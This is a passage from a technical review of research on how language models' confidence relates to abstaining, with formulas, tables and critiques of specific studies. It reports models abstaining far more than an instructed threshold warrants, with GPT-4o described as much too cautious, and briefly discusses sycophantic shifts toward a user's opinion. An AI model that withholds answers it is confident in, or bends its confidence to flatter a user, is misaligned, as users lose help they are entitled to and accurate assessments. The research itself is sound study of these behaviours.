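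In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the models to give a number. Severity or anxious wording significantly changed that number in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. The numbers are estimates of medical risk, not the models' confidence in their own answers, so they do not show that higher stakes lower confidence. Some of the change may also reflect how people use words like "rare" differently in different contexts. Both experiments are needed to tell whether a model is only more reluctant to answer or has changed the answer it would give.

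A realistic story can also influence a model through details unrelated to the stakes. *FRAGILE*, a benchmark that includes legal judgments and medical triage, keeps the facts of a case the same but changes how the prompt tells them, for example by making the narration more vivid or giving it a moral slant. On average, 28.6% of the models' decisions flipped, consistently in the direction the framing favoured. Telling the models which values to apply did not reliably prevent this. *FRAGILE* does not measure whether models decline to decide, but if the prompt about the father on warfarin is longer, sadder and more vivid than the one about the quiz player, a difference in abstention could come from the storytelling. The two prompts should match in length and tone, and differ only in what will happen if the answer is wrong.

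## Does a model's confidence decide whether it abstains?

When a model answers a question it should have declined, its confidence may have had no effect on the decision, or its confidence threshold for answering may be too low. Better calibration would help only in the second case. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then checked whether that confidence predicted abstention once the option was available. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Confidence influenced abstention in all four, but much more loosely than if each model had abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

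### From forced answers to a free choice

Kumaran and colleagues took their questions from SimpleQA and made them multiple choice by having a language model write three wrong options for each. In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 of these questions without the option to abstain. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were far too high, so they flattened them by dividing the scores $L(y)$ by a constant before applying the softmax function. They chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions. It was about 4 or 5 for three of the models and 29 for DeepSeek. In a separate call, each model saw its own answer again and rated it on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

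The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence from the first phase and $D$ is how easy the question is, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. The fitted curve's implied threshold, $-(\beta_0 + \beta_D D)/\beta_C$, is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. Its policy temperature, $1/|\beta_C|$, measures how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. A model that followed a threshold exactly would have a policy temperature of 0.

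For DeepSeek, the coefficients are $\beta_0 = 4.364$, $\beta_C = -5.461$ and $\beta_D = -0.481$. On a question of average difficulty ($D = 0.65$), the implied threshold is 0.74 and the policy temperature is 0.18. DeepSeek therefore abstains on about 73% of these questions when its confidence is one temperature below the threshold (0.56), and on about 27% when its confidence is one temperature above it (0.92).

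| Model | Accuracy, forced answers | Abstention rate, free choice | Accuracy among answered questions | Implied threshold | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 0.68 | 0.22 |

(The accuracy among answered questions is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong responses. For Gemma and Qwen, it is two or three points lower than the figure in the paper.)

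GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the others. The published value is 0.77, but the coefficients for a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor give 0.56. The published value seems to come from a version with more predictors.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention much better than the question's difficulty, how easily related text could be found on Wikipedia, or features of the question's wording and topic. Its standardised effect was about ten times that of any of these. Still, much of the behaviour remained unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106 and difficulty alone 0.019.

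The prompt for the free choice makes the implied thresholds hard to interpret. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct answer, and added that it is better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct option, but a model that took the warning into account should have become less confident. If its confidence in an answer was 0.8 when one option had to be correct, assuming that a fifth of the questions had no correct option should have lowered it to 0.64. Some abstentions that seem to result from a high threshold may therefore result from lower confidence. The advice to be safe may also have raised the threshold.

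A follow-up experiment shows how much this wording can matter. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, showed models their own earlier answers to SimpleQA questions and asked whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of questions with the same kind of warning and 35% without it. For Gemma 3, the rates were 68% and 46%. A larger Qwen model hardly changed, at 9% with the warning and 10% without. An implied threshold therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and could be very different with another prompt.

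Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. This weakens the result for "all four models", because Llama was the only model in the sample that almost always answered, and the decisions of such a model are the least likely to depend on its confidence. About 40 abstentions are few for estimating a curve, but they could have shown roughly whether Llama abstained on the questions where its confidence was lowest. The follow-up did analyse models with abstention rates of 4% to 7%.

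### Changing confidence from inside

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, if something else affected both. To test this, in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's internal activations, the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. They took 25 questions where Gemma's best answer had a much higher probability than the abstain option, and 25 where the two probabilities were close. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high-confidence" direction. Steering means adding a small multiple of this direction to the activations at the end of a prompt to raise the model's confidence, or subtracting it to lower confidence.

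Gemma's confidence could affect whether it answered, but it was a weak guide to which answers were correct. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This implies that about half of the additional answers were right, so the abstentions they replaced were poorly chosen.

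Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several routes. Steering might move probability from the abstain option to the answers, or it might change how the model acts at a given level of confidence. Each unit of steering changed the log-odds of abstaining by −0.82, cutting the odds by 56%. The estimated effect was −0.55 through the first route (67% of the total effect) and −0.22 through the second (26%). A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three effects sum to more than the total because effects in a logistic model are not additive, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first route's percentage from 67% to 71%.

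Part of this result follows from how the first route is measured. The measure is the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of the abstain option. Gemma outputs whichever option is most probable, so a measure that includes the probability of abstaining is bound to explain much of the abstention. The steering direction has a similar problem. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how probable abstention was, so they may have found a direction for abstaining as much as one for confidence.

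The follow-up deals with this problem better. Kumaran built steering directions for Gemma 4 31B from activations recorded just after a forced answer, before any prompt mentioned abstention. One direction separated answers with high and low verbal confidence, and another did the same for token-probability confidence. Kumaran removed the overlap between the two, then steered the model with what remained of each while it decided whether to commit to an answer. Both directions changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Steering toward low verbal confidence clearly raised abstention, while steering toward high verbal confidence lowered it less, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. This is good evidence that something related to confidence affects abstention, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

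### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. It told the model to rate silently how likely its answer was to be correct, to give the answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise to choose the fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Kumaran and colleagues added the stated threshold $T$ to their logistic model, with confidence $C$ now also in percent:

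$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

If we ignore difficulty, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when $T = aC + b$, where the scale $a$ is $-\beta_C/\beta_T$ and the shift $b$ is $-\beta_0/\beta_T$. A one-point rise in confidence offsets a rise of $a$ points in the threshold. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a policy temperature ($1/\beta_T$) of 0.

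| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature (points) | Threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less as their confidence rose, but none applied the threshold accurately. GPT-4o was much too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than 10% sure, it would still have abstained about half the time at 60% confidence.

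The last column of the table leaves out the difficulty term, which was large for DeepSeek. Including it raises the figure for a question of average difficulty to about 96% for DeepSeek, 62% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen. On such questions, DeepSeek was too willing to answer at high thresholds, although it looks close to ideal in the table and Kumaran and colleagues describe it that way. The fitted curve implies that, when its confidence was 80%, DeepSeek would have answered nearly half of these questions even if the prompt had demanded more than 100% confidence, which is impossible.

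Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stated threshold changes the model's decision but leaves its confidence essentially unchanged. The threshold rule requires confidence to stay the same, but their experiment does not show that it does. They measured confidence before the model had seen any threshold, so the threshold could not have affected that measurement. The measurement predicts the decision, which shows that the model uses something like its earlier confidence, but not that this confidence stays the same when the threshold appears. The probabilities they recorded in the same run as the decision were already affected by the threshold, so they cannot show this either.

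### Why follow a threshold but not a penalty?

These results seem to conflict with the flat abstention curves in RiskEval. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as effectively unresponsive to penalties stated in a prompt. The range of stakes does not explain the difference, because RiskEval's penalties of 0.1 to 100 correspond to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%, nearly the same range that Kumaran and colleagues used.

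The models' gradual response explains a little of this. With GPT-4o's policy temperature of 31 points, raising the threshold from 91% to 99% (increasing the penalty from 10 to 100) would raise a 50% abstention rate only to about 57%, which a test limited to heavy penalties could easily miss. But going from 9% to 99% would multiply the odds of abstaining by 18, raising a 15% rate to about 76%. Wang and colleagues would have noticed a change of that size in RiskEval.

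Kumaran and colleagues gave models the threshold as a percentage, whereas a model given a penalty first has to work out the threshold. Moon's comparison of the two wordings suggests that this extra step isn't the main obstacle for small open models. It could still be an obstacle for larger models, which follow the rest of the instruction better, but nobody seems to have tested both wordings on them.

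Models might also need a reminder to consult their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told them to rate their answer, compare the rating with the threshold and act on the result. Wang and colleagues' second prompt gave only a general reminder to abstain when confidence is too low, and it had no effect. The prompt did not define "too low", so this result does not show whether a reminder with a specific threshold would work.

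The exact wording of the prompt is a better-supported explanation. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o largely failed for Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about 34% above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that reached 100% abstention. Gemma's good result in the table therefore comes from a prompt chosen because it made the model abstain when it should. With the original prompt, Gemma would have resembled the models in RiskEval. Moon's added line about replying "I abstain" had a similarly large effect. Moon also reports that in experiments by Zong and colleagues, the coverage of Llama 3 8B collapsed when the model was simply permitted to say "I don't know".

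The tasks and models also differ, and no study has varied these while keeping the rest fixed. Kumaran and colleagues used short factual questions with four options, and the models replied with a single digit (DeepSeek often wrote more). RiskEval used harder questions, including multi-step mathematics, and mostly newer models. Abstaining meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help in one study and earning 0 points in the other, and the first may be more attractive. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o responded to instructed thresholds in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, but it was also one of the six models in the study by Wu and colleagues whose average score barely improved when the prompt included the payoffs.

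Differences in how the studies measured confidence cannot explain the flat abstention curves, because counting abstentions doesn't require measuring confidence. They may explain why the two studies describe the link between confidence and decisions so differently. Wang and colleagues measured policy consistency, which checks every decision against the threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues tested only whether abstention tended to fall as confidence rose. GPT-4o passes the looser test but would score much lower on the stricter one because it is too cautious. Kumaran and colleagues also compared verbal and token-probability confidence in the same experiment. Both predicted abstention under instructed thresholds in all four models, so the basic result does not depend on which one they used.

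Training can make models respond to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* rewarded models under the usual penalty rule, and different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a single model trained for all of them. Models can evidently learn to act cautiously, but adjusting that caution to a number in the prompt is harder.

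### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token-probability confidence did. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. (The main text gives 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities, but the supplement gives 0.746, and the follow-up found almost the same figure as the supplement.) Yet verbal confidence improved predictions of abstention in every model, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. It seemed to contain information about whether the model would abstain that wasn't about whether its answer was right.

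Kumaran's follow-up examines this directly. A model first answers a question without knowing that it will be able to abstain, and in a separate call reports its confidence. Later it sees the question and its answer again, without the confidence rating, and decides whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The decision-truth gap compares how well the same confidence figures predict two outcomes:

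$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term measures how well confidence separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds, and the second is the usual AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A positive gap means confidence predicts whether the model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table gives the results for SimpleQA, with verbal confidence on the ten-step scale. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

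| Model | Verbal: correctness | Verbal: abstention | Verbal gap | Token: correctness | Token: abstention | Token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Kumaran repeated this on MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option question set. Over the eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap was 0.13 for verbal confidence and 0.02 for token-probability confidence. When the models gave verbal confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the median gap was 0.20, excluding one combination in which almost every reply was 100. The contrast persisted when Kumaran removed the warning from the abstention prompt.

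### Is abstention just a threshold on a noisy estimate?

The gap can be positive even when nothing is wrong with a model's verbal confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident in 60 answers and 40% confident in another 40, and abstains on the second group. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.79, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence ones are right. The gap is 0.21, although the model is using its confidence as it should.

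Verbal confidence might therefore be just a noisy estimate of correctness to which the model applies a threshold. Kumaran's alternative is that it also includes a readiness to commit to the answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To choose between these accounts, Kumaran used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. He fitted a linear regression to predict each verbal rating from the token probability, then took the residual, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the predicted rating is 0.70 and the actual rating is 0.85, the residual is 0.15. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If there is a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

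The results matched the second pattern. The verbal residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In the reverse analysis, the part of token-probability confidence that verbal confidence could not predict still predicted both correctness (AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63). The effect size varied a lot. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the verbal residual predicted abstention at only 0.54, so most of the information its verbal ratings gave about whether it would abstain was already in the token probabilities.

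The test does not fully rule out the simpler account, because noise can also affect decisions. Suppose two answers both have a token-probability confidence of 0.70, but noise lowers one verbal rating to 0.60 and raises the other to 0.80. If the model applies a threshold of 0.70 to these ratings, it withholds the first answer and gives the second. The residual then predicts abstention even though it is only noise.

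For this to happen in the experiment, the same noise would have to affect two separate calls, since the model did not see its rating when it made the decision. The noise would have to come from something stable in how the model processes the question and answer, perhaps how familiar the answer looks. But a stable influence that affects both the rating and the decision and is unrelated to the truth is hard to distinguish from Kumaran's readiness to commit, so the two accounts would differ mainly in terminology.

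Kumaran also makes too much of the combinations in which the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, to as low as 0.40. Kumaran takes this to mean that lower residual confidence went with more correct answers, which extra evidence about correctness could not produce. But a coarse rating scale can create this pattern by itself. Among answers with the same verbal rating, those with the highest token probabilities have the highest predicted ratings and therefore the lowest residuals, and they are also the most likely to be right. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 gave a numerical rating of 100 to nearly 99% of its MMLU-Pro answers, and the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.22, close to one minus the AUROC of 0.79 for token probabilities. The same effect should lower the residual's AUROC for abstention, so it does not undermine the main finding.

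Gemma 4's activations provide separate support. Kumaran trained one simple classifier to predict from them whether an answer was right, and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. Using activations from just after the answer, before the abstention prompt appeared, the correctness classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the abstention classifier reached 0.94. All the confidence measures together predicted abstention with an AUROC of only about 0.82. The two classifiers also relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations.

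This affects how to interpret verbal confidence on dangerous questions. If a model reports 85% confidence in a drug name for a quiz and 70% when someone is about to take the drug, the drop may reflect less readiness to commit to the answer, rather than a lower estimate that it is correct. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it does not show that this happens, but it makes it much more plausible.

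### Do the results extend to reasoning models?

Kumaran also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Across four question sets per model, the gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16, so verbal confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

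The explanation for the gap is much less secure here. Token probabilities were available for only 7 of the 16 combinations, and in 4 of those they predicted correctness less well than verbal confidence did. A reasoning model's reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this by interrupting most reasoning traces 95% of the way through, but the resulting figures were still weak.

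The residual analysis depends on a good stand-in for the evidence about correctness. After Kumaran removed what token probabilities and actual correctness could predict, verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But token probabilities are a poor stand-in, so verbal confidence would probably have kept most of that power under either account. Controlling for actual correctness does not solve the problem, because a model can be right by luck or wrong despite good evidence.

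In this design, the model also has its earlier reasoning in context both when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to commit. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" in that reasoning may lower the rating and prompt an abstention without any separate internal state.

The strength of the effect is also uncertain. Kumaran measured how much of the variation in verbal confidence was associated with the later decision, after accounting for correctness. In the main text, the median share is 0.25, and the decision's share is larger than that of correctness in 14 of the 16 combinations. In the supplement, the figures are 0.14 and 13 combinations. The decision therefore has the larger share in most combinations in both versions, but in Gemini 3 Flash the two shares were about equal on the two easier question sets.

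## What does posterior-minus-prior confidence measure?

In the experiments by Kumaran, verbal confidence tracked a model's later decision to commit more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. A drop in verbal confidence after a prompt mentions danger could therefore have several causes. To study such changes, researchers measure confidence before and after a stated event and subtract. For a single proposition, such as "nitrofurantoin is the right answer", the confidence shift is

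$$\Delta = p_{\text{posterior}} - p_{\text{prior}}$$

If a model's confidence in nitrofurantoin rises from 0.70 to 0.85, Δ is +0.15. The meaning of this rise depends on what happened between the two measurements. The model may have worked through how each of the four drugs affects warfarin, or read a table of drug interactions. The user may have said "I'm fairly sure it's nitrofurantoin", or mentioned that their father will take the drug tonight. Reasoning and the table can justify a rise, and so can the user's opinion if the user knows something about drugs. The father's plans don't change how the drugs affect warfarin, so a calibrated model given only this information should have a Δ of 0.

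The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule gives the posterior that should follow from a prior and a piece of evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate this rule when they update their beliefs within a prompt. Checking whether the shift between two confidence readings is the right size therefore requires a separate test.

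### Before and after reasoning

When a model reasons and then answers, its two confidence figures concern slightly different things. Finlay and colleagues built their training method, CALIBER, around this difference. They write the two quantities as

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the model's written reasoning, $\hat y$ its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the question, averaged over all the answers it might give. Afterwards, it estimates whether the one answer it gave is right.

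A CALIBER model writes its prior confidence, reasoning, answer and posterior confidence in a single reply. During training, it answers each mathematics problem 32 times. If 24 of the answers are right, the target for the prior is 0.75 in all 32 replies, while the target for the posterior is 1 in the 24 right replies and 0 in the other 8. The reward for each confidence figure is 1 minus its squared distance from its target, and the model gets further reward for right answers and correct formatting.

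Matching the targets in this way matters more for the posterior than for the prior. A model that cannot yet predict which answer it will give should report a prior of 0.75 even if the target in each reply is 1 or 0, because 0.75 has the smallest average squared distance from 24 ones and 8 zeros. Using the success rate as the prior's target only makes the training signal less noisy. But a model whose posterior is trained towards 0.75 in every reply would learn to ignore whatever distinguishes a good answer from a bad one.

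Finlay and colleagues tested this by swapping the two targets. They trained on mathematics and measured the posterior's calibration on mathematics, GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Swapping the targets increased calibration error on the last three for both the 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models. The larger model's error on GPQA was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with matched ones. On mathematics, the smaller model's error was slightly lower with swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028).

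The shared target also made the prior hard to train. The algorithm learns by comparing replies to the same question, and when their priors are similar, the rewards for those priors are too. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the priors collapsed to a handful of values. They therefore trained the prior alone first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps and 100 of the larger model's.

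The table shows the average shift in percentage points after this training. The larger model's averages in the last row are calculated from the other rows.

| Questions | 7B, right answers | 7B, wrong answers | 30B, right answers | 30B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.0 | −8.1 | −6.8 | −26.6 |
| GPQA | −6.2 | −10.2 | −24.2 | −38.4 |
| TriviaQA | +17.1 | +2.7 | −10.2 | −36.0 |
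| SimpleQA | +4.0 | −3.3 | −34.4 | −43.4 |
| Average outside mathematics | +4.97 | −3.61 | −22.9 | −39.3 |

On every question set, the shift in confidence was more positive for right answers than for wrong ones, by 4 to 14 points in the smaller model and 9 to 26 in the larger. The smaller model's shift averaged +4.97 for right answers and −3.61 for wrong ones, but its direction varied by question set. On GPQA its confidence fell even for right answers, and on TriviaQA it rose even for wrong ones.

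One published example shows how reasoning can lower confidence. The smaller model first gave itself an 80% chance of solving a problem about the spread of flu, where the answer had to be a whole number. Its equation gave about 13.5, so it guessed 14, incorrectly, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

The larger model's confidence fell on every question set, even when it was right. Most of the fall seems to correct a prior that was far too high, so the fall alone doesn't show that reasoning makes this model doubt itself. On GPQA, its prior averaged 0.89 both for questions it later answered correctly and for those it got wrong. Its posterior averaged 0.59, close to its accuracy of 58%. On SimpleQA, its prior averaged 0.88, although it got only 5% of the questions right.

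If a model's confidence is calibrated both before and after reasoning, its average shift over all answers should be about zero. Suppose a model reports 0.70 on each of 100 questions before reasoning. Afterwards, it reports 0.90 on 60 of them and gets 54 right, and reports 0.40 on the other 40 and gets 16 right. It is calibrated both times. Its confidence rises by an average of 8.6 points on the 70 right answers and falls by an average of 20 points on the 30 wrong ones. These shifts total +600 and −600 points, so the average over all 100 answers is zero. An average shift far from zero, like the larger CALIBER model's, means that the prior or the posterior is miscalibrated.

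### Confidence in models without special training

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measured verbal confidence before and after answering in two commercial and five open models, none of them trained for the task. The first prompt told the model to consider how complex the problem was, how many steps it needed and how an attempt might fail, but not to solve it. The table gives the results for the commercial models.

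| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

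Confidence was usually more accurate after the model answered than before. The largest gain was Claude's on mathematics, where its prior predicted which problems it would solve no better than chance. On logic, however, Claude's prior separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than its posterior did. The five open models' average AUROC on mathematics rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

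These figures measure how good each reading is, not Δ. Calibration error can fall either because an overconfident model becomes less confident or because an underconfident model becomes more confident.

Kale's work on the open models' internal activations bears more directly on Δ. Kale trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether an answer was right. On factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.696 with activations from before the answer and 0.756 with activations from after it. Kale then trained another predictor, which used only the earlier activations but learned to imitate the later classifier's output. It reached 0.731. On logic, the three figures were 0.628, 0.722 and 0.696, and on mathematics 0.634, 0.668 and 0.652. By these averages, the new predictor closed 53% to 72% of the gap. (Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps from averaging the individual models' percentages.)

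Some of what a model seems to learn by answering is therefore information it already had. If the model's stated prior leaves out some of that information, Δ will include the omission as well as whatever the reasoning revealed. Waiting for the answer also takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as using Kale's predictor.

### How training moves confidence during reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one open 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in three ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a stronger model's correct solutions. With reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each right answer. With on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the probabilities the stronger model gave to each token.

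Li and colleagues compared confidence before, during and after reasoning. Their score is the average of $-\log p$ over the $k$ most probable next tokens, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69. The score can exceed 1 and is not a probability that an answer is right.

The table shows how useful the score was at the start and the end, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems. AUROC measures how well the score before reasoning separated the problems the model would solve from those it would not. The last two columns give the accuracy of a majority vote among all the model's attempts and among the 10% with the highest scores.

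| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all attempts | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the score before reasoning tended to be higher on problems that the model would fail, but the score after reasoning tended to be higher on good attempts. On-policy distillation had nearly the opposite effect. Its early scores were the most useful of the four, but later in the reasoning, wrong attempts had higher scores than right ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful scores during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped low-scoring attempts early, so that the model used only 30% of its token budget, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition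 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

The scores before and after reasoning measure different things, so the difference between them is not a confidence shift. The score before reasoning depends on how certain the model is of the first token it will write, which may be only a choice between two ways to open a solution. The final score averages over every token of the reasoning. Even within the reasoning, a rise in the score can accompany a wrong answer. In the distilled model, scores rose more in wrong attempts than in right ones, whereas CALIBER's shifts were always more favourable for right answers.

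### Evidence and advice

When a model receives evidence between the two readings, the proposition can stay the same. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how a sentence of evidence changes the relative probability of two ways to complete a text. In one example, the text ends with "My favourite author is", the two completions are William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers social observers. For completions $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the observed update is

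$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

If Shakespeare is three times as probable as Austen before the evidence and half as probable as Austen after it, the update is $\log 0.5 - \log 3 = -1.79$. A negative update means a shift towards Austen.

Adding evidence also adds text, which can change confidence by itself. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered language models' confidence, but it also lowered their accuracy, so the loss of confidence may have been partly justified. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in identical pieces of reasoning, changing only the surrounding context. Average confidence was higher when the prompt contained additional context than when it contained only the problem. To isolate the effect of evidence, researchers therefore need to compare confidence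 after the evidence with confidence after an uninformative passage of similar length.

Advice combines information with social pressure. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told them another model's answer and accuracy. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary both. Compared with no advice, and averaged over accuracy levels, contrary advice lowered the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B in its original answer by 0.48, and agreement raised it by 0.09.

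Some of this shift cannot have been a response to information. Advice that is 50% accurate on a two-option question provides no information about the correct answer. Yet when the model could not see its original answer and its initial confidence was below 0.77, contrary advice of this kind changed its answer more than half the time.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) divides the shift by asking for the same probability with three prompts. The first gives only the evidence, the second adds that an unnamed person expects a certain outcome, and the third attributes that opinion to the user. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.78. The unnamed person's opinion then accounts for a shift of 0.06, and attributing it to the user adds another 0.12. *BASIL* calls this extra shift sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. That seems right if the user and the stranger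 are equally well informed. But a user who asks about their own father may know things that a stranger does not, which would be a reason to give their opinion more weight.

### When the model learns only the stakes

Stating the stakes gives a model no new evidence or advice. If its confidence then shifts, the model may have reasoned for longer, reacted to the extra text, become less willing to commit, or lowered its estimate of being right without any reason. We cannot tell from the size of Δ which of these caused the shift.

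Wang and colleagues found that average confidence stayed flat across penalties, but confidence on individual questions may still have changed, because rises on some questions can cancel falls on others.

The mean signed shift, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i$, measures whether confidence went up or down overall. The mean absolute shift, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$, measures how much it moved, regardless of direction. In the earlier example of 100 questions, confidence rose by 20 points on 60 questions and fell by 30 on the other 40, so the mean signed shift is 0 and the mean absolute shift is 24 points.

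A different weakness of the mean absolute shift is that random variation makes it positive even if nothing happens between the two readings. If a model reports 0.80 or 0.90 with equal probability each time, its two readings will differ by 10 points half the time, so its mean absolute shift will be 5 points. Researchers can measure this variation by asking the same question twice in separate conversations and subtracting one reading from the other.

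### Confidence in which answer?

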